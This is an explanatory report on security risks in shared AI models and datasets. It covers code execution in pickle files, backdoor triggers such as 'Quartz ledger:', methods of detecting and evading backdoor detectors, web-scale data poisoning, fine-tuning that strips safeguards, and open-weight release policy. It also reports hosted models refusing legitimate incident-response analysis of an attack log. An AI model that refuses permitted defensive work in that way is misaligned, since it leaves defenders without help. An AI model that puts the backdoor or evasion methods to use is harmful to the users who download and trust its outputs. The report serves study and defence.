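A company that has secured its software packages still has to decide whether to trust the models and data it downloads. Suppose an attacker publishes a lookalike of Bumble's detector. Loading the file could run code that steals the company's cloud keys. Or the file could load safely but have a backdoor in its weights that lets through any picture with a white square in the corner. An attacker could also alter a public dataset, so that the company trains the same flaw into its own detector.

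A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about the others, though people often treat them as one. A file format that can't run code can still hold backdoored weights, and a scanner for harmful code doesn't check what the model has learned.

### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving a program's data to a file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, stores models as pickle data inside a ZIP file. Pickle data is a list of instructions for rebuilding what was saved, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. One of the instructions calls a function by name, because some objects can only be rebuilt that way. Whoever made the file chooses the function, so an attacker can pick one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands have the same rights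 as the program that loaded the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

A safetensors file holds only a model's weights, stored as tables of numbers, and a header that gives each table's name, size and position. The program that loads the file copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, but an attacker might still exploit a bug in the loading program. The user also needs code that describes the network, and may get it from the same stranger who supplied the weights.

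Other model formats besides pickle are also risky. Models made with the Keras library can include Lambda layers, which hold custom code. In TensorFlow's format, attackers can misuse ordinary operations that read files or contact other machines. Ali and Case note that blocking these operations would also break harmless models.

### Scans of Hugging Face

Most scanners check a model file against a list of dangerous functions without loading the file. An attacker can evade these scanners by using an unlisted function that does the same job, or by compressing the file in a format they can't open.

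Ali and Case built a scanner, ModelShield, that loads and runs each model in a separate process and records its system calls. It flags a model only when those calls form a harmful sequence, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 from Hugging Face and the rest from ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there. An earlier scan that they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, but it used a different method, so the two rates don't show a trend.

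Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It connected to an outside computer from which the attacker could send commands. People or automated programs had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had caught it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. By 19 August, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which were real-world malware.

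Ali and Case also compared the scanners on a test set that other researchers had put together:

| Scanner | Found, of the 41 on Hugging Face | Found, of 84 malicious test models | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, because the 41 models counted there are the ones ModelShield itself found. The test set is a fairer measure, and ModelShield missed 37 models in it. Of these, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or a package that the test machine didn't have, so some of them could have worked on a victim's computer.

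To look for models that ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together, those scanners flagged 8 malicious models and 557 harmless ones, or about 70 false alarms for each malicious model. ModelShield had already caught 5 of the 8. On any large hub, false alarms will outnumber the malicious models found unless a scanner almost never flags a harmless model. At a rate of one malicious model in 2,600, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would produce about 26 false alarms for each malicious model. A scanner that made no errors on 252 harmless models could still have a 1% false alarm rate, because the test is too small to rule it out.

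Safety labels on a model hub can also give false reassurance. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face's scanners marked malicious models in the Skops format as "Safe" rather than "Not checked", although none of the scanners supported that format. The scanners also marked harmless Keras models with Lambda layers as "Unsafe".

Running every model takes longer than reading its file, but it is still practical. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can check about 4,856 models a day, almost twice the average daily number in the Hugging Face scan. However, it skips files over 5 gigabytes, which leaves out many large language models. A hub could avoid much of this work by accepting only weights-only formats, but it would then have to turn away older models and those that need custom code.

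### How a model learns a backdoor

The two-input filter from earlier sections blocks a picture if 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 is above zero. Suppose it has a third input, *t*, which is 1 if the picture contains a white square and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker adds forbidden pictures with the square to the training data and labels them harmless. Training can fit these labels, without making more mistakes on the other pictures, by giving *t* a large negative weight:

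score = 2*a* − *b* − 10*t* − 0.5

The backdoored filter still blocks a forbidden picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which scores 0.5. Adding the square lowers the score to −9.5, and the picture gets through. For every picture without the square, *t* is 0 and the score is the same as in the clean filter. An accuracy test on ordinary pictures therefore gives the same result for both filters, however many pictures it uses.

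Further training on clean pictures wouldn't repair this filter either. The weight of *t* has no effect on pictures without the square, so training on them wouldn't change it. But in a deep network, the weights that respond to the trigger also affect the output on clean pictures, so clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a language model trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some training questions begin with "Quartz ledger:", and on those it learns to agree with the user instead. The finished model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would have without the backdoor, but repeats the user's mistake almost every time the phrase appears.

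Such a phrase is practically impossible to guess. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, which allows about six billion billion combinations. Ordinary benchmarks don't help find it either. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored models lost less than 1% on a standard test of conversation, while their triggers worked more than 94% of the time.

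### Looking for backdoors

Researchers have made progress on finding backdoors, mostly simple ones in small models. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, paid for several years of this work under its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computing.

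Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop backdoor-like faults without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A detector may therefore correctly flag a hidden weakness that nobody planted. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for large language models.

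Microsoft announced research on a scanner for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner's false positive rate was low. The scanner gets the suspect model to write freely, since it may repeat pieces of the poisoned training data, and then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. On models trained to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 pieces of text was related to it. This result covers a single backdoor, but it suggests that free writing gives a weak signal when the trigger is a topic or attitude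 instead of a fixed phrase.

Khilar tried to find backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, and compares this with the changes in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same original. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested attacks designed to evade the method. One kept the backdoor out of the early layers that the method examines and filled those layers with other changes, which reduced the score to 0 of 16. In another, training penalised the signal that the method measures, and the method failed every time while the backdoor still worked perfectly. The experiments used small models and an artificial task, so they can't show how well the method would work on a leading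 model.

The best published result that Khilar cites for scanners that run the suspect model is 36 of 41 backdoored models detected, with no false alarms. A defender can also monitor a model's inputs while it is in use. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors scored above 0.94 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on a simple, well-learned trigger. A trigger that depended on context was harder for most of them to detect.

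Backdoor detectors that score well in one test often do worse in another. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 models with detectors that need no clean data, and the detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, the kind that people download. Cryptographers have also proved that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the parameters will find. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors planted by poisoning are easier to recover.

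### Buying part of a dataset for $60

Many large image datasets, like Open Images, are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a picture can change after the dataset's makers check it. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses.

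For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of captioned pictures. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. To test the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In one test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a particular harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. In another, they tried to make the model give a chosen picture a false label, and succeeded 60% of the time.

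The researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

Editors usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article said when it was copied. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, though account blocks and editing limits would have kept an attacker from reaching that figure.

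Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of each picture, so that a user's software can reject any picture that has changed, and the makers of six of the ten datasets did so. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download program. The check is safe, but it also rejects harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other online pictures had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that editors could correct it first. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

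### 250 documents

Research on poisoning usually measured how much data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data. On that view, large models would be safer, because even a small share of their training data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, as they would in practice.

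Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. Dividing this by the size of each training set gives the share:

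| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the larger model, the attacker needs less than 1/600 of the data that assumption implied. This also weakens an objection in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, who found that researchers assumed attackers could alter much more data than most companies take from public sources. For a language model trained on the web, the share of data the attacker controls hardly matters if they can insert a few hundred documents.

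Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. In one test, a model learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Another backdoor made a model switch from English to German.

These behaviours are narrow and easy to measure, and a more complicated one, such as sabotaging code only in certain projects, might need more examples. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. More training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor, slowly and by varying amounts. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. The experiment shows that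 size alone didn't protect the models tested, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages would be enough to compromise a commercial model.

### Lohn's repository and what exists now

In *Poison in the Well* (2021), Lohn proposed ways to protect shared models and data. He wanted the US government to identify the resources that critical systems use most and keep "known-good versions" of them in a separate repository, each with a score for how far users could trust it. If that was too much, a list of the resources with their hashes would at least let people check that they had the right file. He criticized machine-learning libraries for often skipping this check or using MD5, a hashing method that lets an attacker make a good file and a bad one with the same hash.

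Six large image datasets now have cryptographic hashes. Free tools also let developers sign a model by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A user who knows whose signature to expect can then tell if someone swapped or altered the file after signing. But a signature doesn't show that the model was clean to begin with. A developer who has unknowingly trained a backdoored model on poisoned data will still sign it. An intruder who controls the signing process can also get a genuine signature, as in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

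Provenance records list the data, code and earlier models that went into a model. Lohn supported such inventories for government projects. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, the records can be used to identify which models to check. They depend on developers filling them in honestly, and a developer who started from a stranger's model may not know what went into it.

| Protection | Code in a model file | Backdoor in the weights | Altered dataset |
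|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only format | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| Malware scanner | Finds some cases | No help | No help |
| Hash or signature | Detects changes made after publication | Detects changes made after publication | Detects changes made after publication |
| Provenance record | Shows who made the file | Shows which data and models to suspect | Shows which models to check |

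Anyone can upload to public hubs, and the checks are mostly automatic, which makes them almost the opposite of Lohn's repository. A smaller, vetted collection would protect users from files that run code, because experts can inspect those files or convert them to a safer format, but it would do less about backdoors. Lohn also asked for more competitions to detect tampered models, and noted that TrojAI, the only one he had found, used very simple image models. The programme later expanded to language and other fields, with public datasets and leaderboard, but according to its final report, defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A repository's operators could therefore promise that a language model is the one its maker released, but calling it "known-good" would overstate what they know.

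### Whether open data helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a dataset makes targeted poisoning easier. An attacker can read its list of web addresses, look for expired domains and buy the ones with the most pictures or the most useful captions. Wikipedia's public records of its edits and snapshots made the snapshots' timing predictable.

Keeping the list secret would stop an attacker from choosing pictures so precisely, but it gives less protection to a model trained on text from the open web. The attacker Souly and colleagues describe needs a few hundred documents to be collected, and could publish many more in the hope that enough are. Private data offers better protection when it doesn't come from the web. Bumble collected its pictures through its own apps, so an outsider would have had to send pictures through those apps and also get them wrongly labelled.

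Open data also makes poisoning easier to find, though only for people who know what to look for. Carlini and colleagues could search for past attacks because the lists were public and, for one dataset, they had the original pictures. Nobody outside a company can do the same with its private data. But even in open data, poisoned documents can be hard to pick out, since 250 among the roughly 155 million in the larger training set are one in about 620,000. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce about 155,000 false alarms, even if it caught all 250.

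The search becomes much easier once someone has a suspected trigger. If a method like Khilar's returns the word "ledger", anyone with the training data can look for documents in which that word comes before something strange, remove them, and retrain the model. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. Outsiders can do that too if the data is open, but for most open-weight models they have only the weights.

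## Whether to release model weights

Attackers can study published weights to attack that model or a system built on it. They can also run the model as a tool against other targets, such as a company's network. This second use is the main worry with a leading language model, whereas a small image filter would not help anyone break into a network.

### The case for restricting release

The argument for withholding weights usually has three premises:

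- Nobody can recall weights after their release.
- Weights give attackers white-box access.
- Attackers can remove the safeguards that developers train into a model.

The conclusion is that developers should withhold some models.

A release of model weights can't be undone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains that a developer and the websites that host a model can stop new downloads, but existing copies keep working. Even a limited release is hard to contain. Meta tried to control who could have the weights of its LLaMA 1 language model in March 2023, but copies soon spread from user to user. By contrast, a company that runs a model only on its own servers can close accounts or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The harm from a mistaken release often shrinks as better models appear, but people still make sexual images of real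 women with old image generators because these work well enough.

The second premise is also true, but white-box access helps much more in some cases than in others. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that all the attacks they describe are possible to some extent without it, though they are harder. Researchers fooled Clarifai's secret model by practising on public ones. Withholding a filter's weights therefore helps most if attackers have no similar model to practise on.

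The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides evidence for the third premise. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are released, the developer also can't monitor or ban the people using them, because it no longer controls access. Even with their refusal training intact, recent open models refused few of the AISI testers' requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but not consistently.

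Safeguards on hosted models fail too. Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft sued, used stolen accounts to get forbidden images from a hosted service. A fair comparison is therefore between released weights, where attackers can permanently remove the safeguards, and hosted models, where safeguards sometimes fail but the provider can repair them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are also true of a harmless bird species classifier. Someone who wants to withhold a model also has to show that releasing it would let attackers do much more than they already can, and that withholding it would delay them long enough to matter.

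### Safeguards that survive modification

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to keep working after someone changes the weights. Most methods adjust a finished model. In circuit breaking, for example, developers train the model further so that harmful text disrupts its internal calculations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. These methods probably fail because they leave the unwanted knowledge in the model and only make it harder to reach.

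O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biology related to biological weapons out of their models by filtering the training data. They tested the models on questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A program first searched every document for listed terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as relevant, using less than 1% as much computing as training the language model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total.

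The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated subjects as the one trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

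Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing about the forbidden subject. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers point out that if the information is easy to find with a search tool, people could also read it themselves, so the model may not add much.

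Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning are also cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $93 to $120 at October 2026 prices for the slightly older H100. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in dataset and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. They did not measure how much such a collection would help an attacker.

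Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found them not consistently harder to make harmful than unfiltered models. Hacking would probably be hard to filter out too, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and network defence. A model without that knowledge would also be less useful for fixing security flaws.

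O'Brien and colleagues list other limits. Their models were small, handled only text, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without knowing the subject. On the standard version of the test, always picking the longest of four answers gives a score of 46%, so the team removed questions that models could guess. Stronger attacks than theirs may exist. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing evidence that this helped, and some models scored higher afterwards.

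A developer has to decide on filtering before training a model, so the method does nothing about the weights that people have already downloaded.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can find faults in an open model and that defenders can run and adapt it privately. They also argue that security shouldn't depend on secrecy and that relying on a few suppliers is itself a risk.

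Kapoor and colleagues write that researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on security and on how models reach their answers. Outsiders can also repeat an experiment only if the model stays available, and companies regularly retire hosted models. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, although it warns about the risks of release. Even with the weights, researchers can't answer some questions without the training data, which most developers keep private.

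Finding a flaw also doesn't repair the copies that people already have. PyPI could block LiteLLM's harmful packages within hours. A developer who learns of a flaw in an open model can publish a better version, but can't make anyone switch to it, so an attacker can keep using the flawed one.

In the best-documented case of a defender needing an open model, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first gave the log to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

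The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what usually takes days. Running the model privately also kept the passwords and keys in the log inside the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact, though this doesn't confirm the refusals.

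Hugging Face runs a hub for open models, so it benefits if people see them as necessary. It still wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could fix the refusals by giving verified defenders a less restricted service, but the log would still have to leave the victim's machines. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions another team that had its "own version" of the experience, but two accounts are too few to show how often this happens.

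Withholding weights wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. An open model helped with the repair, but a future attack could easily use an open model and the repair a closed one.

Kapoor and colleagues compare relying on one model to the world's reliance on a few processor makers. When researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in 2018, a very large share of the world's computers were vulnerable at once. The provider of a hosted model can also change or withdraw it at any time, while a company with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version.

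Open weights do less to prevent a monoculture than this suggests. Many developers build on someone else's public model and may inherit its weaknesses. Few organisations can train a large model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Users of open models therefore also depend on a few developers, though these developers can't cut them off.

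### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should have to be secret, and it should be easy to change. Modern encryption follows this principle. Cryptographers publish an algorithm and spend years trying to break it, while each user protects a short random key. If someone steals the key, the user can quickly make a new one, and the stolen key doesn't help anyone guess it.

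An image filter that works only while its weights are secret is fragile, because someone may steal the weights, copy the model through its API or practise attacks on a similar one. The filter's owner should assume that attackers have something close to the weights, and add protections that still work if they do, such as human review of doubtful pictures.

The practice of publishing cryptographic algorithms is a much weaker argument for publishing a model's weights. A cryptographic algorithm can be public because the key stays secret, but a filter with public weights may have no secret left. The closest equivalent of the published algorithm is the network design and training code, which a developer can release without the weights.

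Weights are also a poor kind of key. Replacing them means training the model again, and the new weights may be close to the old ones. Suppose an attacker has the weights of the two-input filter, 2 and −1, and has altered a picture to (0.8, 1.2) so that it gets through. The owner retrains the filter and gets weights of 1.9 and −1.1, with the same offset. The altered picture now scores

1.9 × 0.8 − 1.1 × 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

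and still gets through. After a change of key, a stolen encryption key can't open new messages. After retraining, the attacker may not have to change anything.

Public scrutiny has a different result for classifiers than for ciphers. When cryptographers break a cipher, users can move to a stronger one that has survived years of attack. Researchers have broken most proposed defences against adversarial examples, and users have no fully secure classifier to move to, but they still learn how far to trust the one they have.

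Kerckhoffs's principle is about protecting the people who use a system, so it has no bearing on whether a language model helps its users attack somebody else. A model with no security flaws can still be good at finding them in other people's software.

### How to assess marginal risk

The case for withholding a model depends on what its release adds. Marginal risk is the difference between two situations:

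marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The risk added by publishing a model's weights depends on what else is available to attackers. Suppose an attacker who practises on a similar public model gets 60% of forbidden pictures past a filter, and one who has the filter's exact weights gets 95% past. Publishing the weights then adds 35 percentage points to the attacker's success rate. If attackers had no similar model and got only 5% past, publishing the weights would add 90 points.

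Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the attackers, their resources and exactly what they would do with the model. A lone hacker and an intelligence service would use it differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. People sent scam emails and forged photographs long before open language models and image generators existed.
3. Describe the existing defences. A spam filter can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it.
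4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If an open model only repeats facts about viruses that are on Wikipedia, it adds little. The assessor can also compare an open release with a hosted version of the same model, but then has to consider how often the host's safeguards fail.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders may be able to use the same model, for example to find flaws in their own software.
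6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was the discussion of cyberattacks in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). An incomplete study can't establish by itself that open models make society less safe, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

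Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but open image generators let people without any skill make them of a chosen person, and many run on a phone or laptop. They thought that recalling the generators was hopeless, but that websites could still remove versions made for this purpose.

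The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Open models are now far better at hacking, so an assessor would have to redo that part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later. It proposes specifying in advance what would trigger a new assessment. It also reports that most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools.

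Kapoor and colleagues say their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can also miss gradual change. If each open model is only slightly more capable than the one before, each release adds little risk, but ten together may add a lot.

### Three releases compared

The six steps give different results for a small image classifier, for the exact model a company built its filter on, and for a language model close to the best available.

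| Step | Small image classifier | Exact base model of a working filter | Near-frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone uses it as a surrogate | Someone prepares pictures that fool the filter | Someone uses it to break into networks |
| Existing risk | Many similar classifiers are public | Attackers can practise on similar models | Criminals have older open models and stolen accounts |
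| Existing defences | The target's query limits and human review | The same, plus any secret fine-tuning | Software updates and network monitoring |
| What release adds | Almost nothing | Gradients close to the filter's own | More ability, with nobody watching |
| New defences | Hardly needed | A different base model or a second filter | Faster repairs, with help from AI |
| Main uncertainty | Whether it reveals private training data | How far fine-tuning changed the weights | What users will add to it later |

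Unless its training data were private, withholding the small classifier would achieve almost nothing, because someone who wants a surrogate can download another classifier. Students and small companies would also lose a useful model.

The base model is more dangerous, but only to the systems built on it. A developer who publishes a detector and also uses it can avoid most of this risk by running a differently trained, unpublished version in its own service, as Bumble may have done. A company that builds on an already public model can't withdraw that model. It can avoid disclosing which model it chose, but this helps only until somebody guesses correctly.

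For the language model, the answer depends heavily on what it is compared with. In July 2026, AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a similar body within NIST. One test simulated a 32-step break-in to a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

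By that comparison, publishing Kimi K3 adds little risk, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal can't do. Such a criminal's best earlier option was the open model GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, and its own safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The marginal risk is therefore greater from criminals without access to a leading model than from those with a stolen account and a way around the safeguards.

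UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network in the test had no alarms and no staff watching it, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The evidence therefore gives more reason for concern about small organisations with poor security than about well-defended ones.

### How much time withholding buys

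If other developers will soon publish an equally capable model, a company that withholds its weights only delays public access to those capabilities. AISI estimated this delay by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched in capability.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
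| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network break-in | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months for AI ability in general. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or planning. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

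Headlines sometimes exaggerate how close open models are to closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind, but capabilities can jump a lot in a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match them between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind the best closed models, and AISI warns that its own figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the April gains.

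Defenders can use the stronger closed models during the delay to find and repair flaws. Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly they install the repairs. Some serving engines still had a known flaw more than a year after Meta fixed it in its own software.

The delay also depends on what other developers do. If one company withholds its weights and five others publish theirs, the fastest of the five determines how long the delay lasts. The delay could grow if several leading developers stopped publishing, or shrink if those that publish distilled more from closed models.

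Withholding weights delays cheap attacks as well as skilled ones, because an open model that catches up may also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one run of the simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

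### Comiter's advice and government policy

Comiter recommended in 2019 that organisations keep the data behind critical AI systems private by default and allow only written, well-reasoned exceptions. He wanted them to encrypt their models and guard them as carefully as passwords, because "if a model is stolen, crafting an attack is relatively easy". He acknowledged that his advice conflicted with the habits of the open-source movement and with US government plans for agencies to share data.

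Comiter's own examples show that secrecy sometimes achieves little. An air force could protect a dataset of an enemy's radar signatures perfectly, but the enemy could rebuild it by measuring its own aircraft. Anyone who buys a self-driving car also gets the model inside it. Comiter suggested avoiding AI where an attack would be easy and its consequences severe. He thought a filter for extremist posts was still worth using, because at worst an attack leaves the social network as it would be without one. His advice is more useful for a military or medical model that one organisation built for its own use than for a general language model that thousands of companies want to adapt.

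An executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to report on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open models.

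The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some obligations, such as certain documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models the law classes as a systemic risk, so the most capable open models have to meet the same requirements as closed ones.

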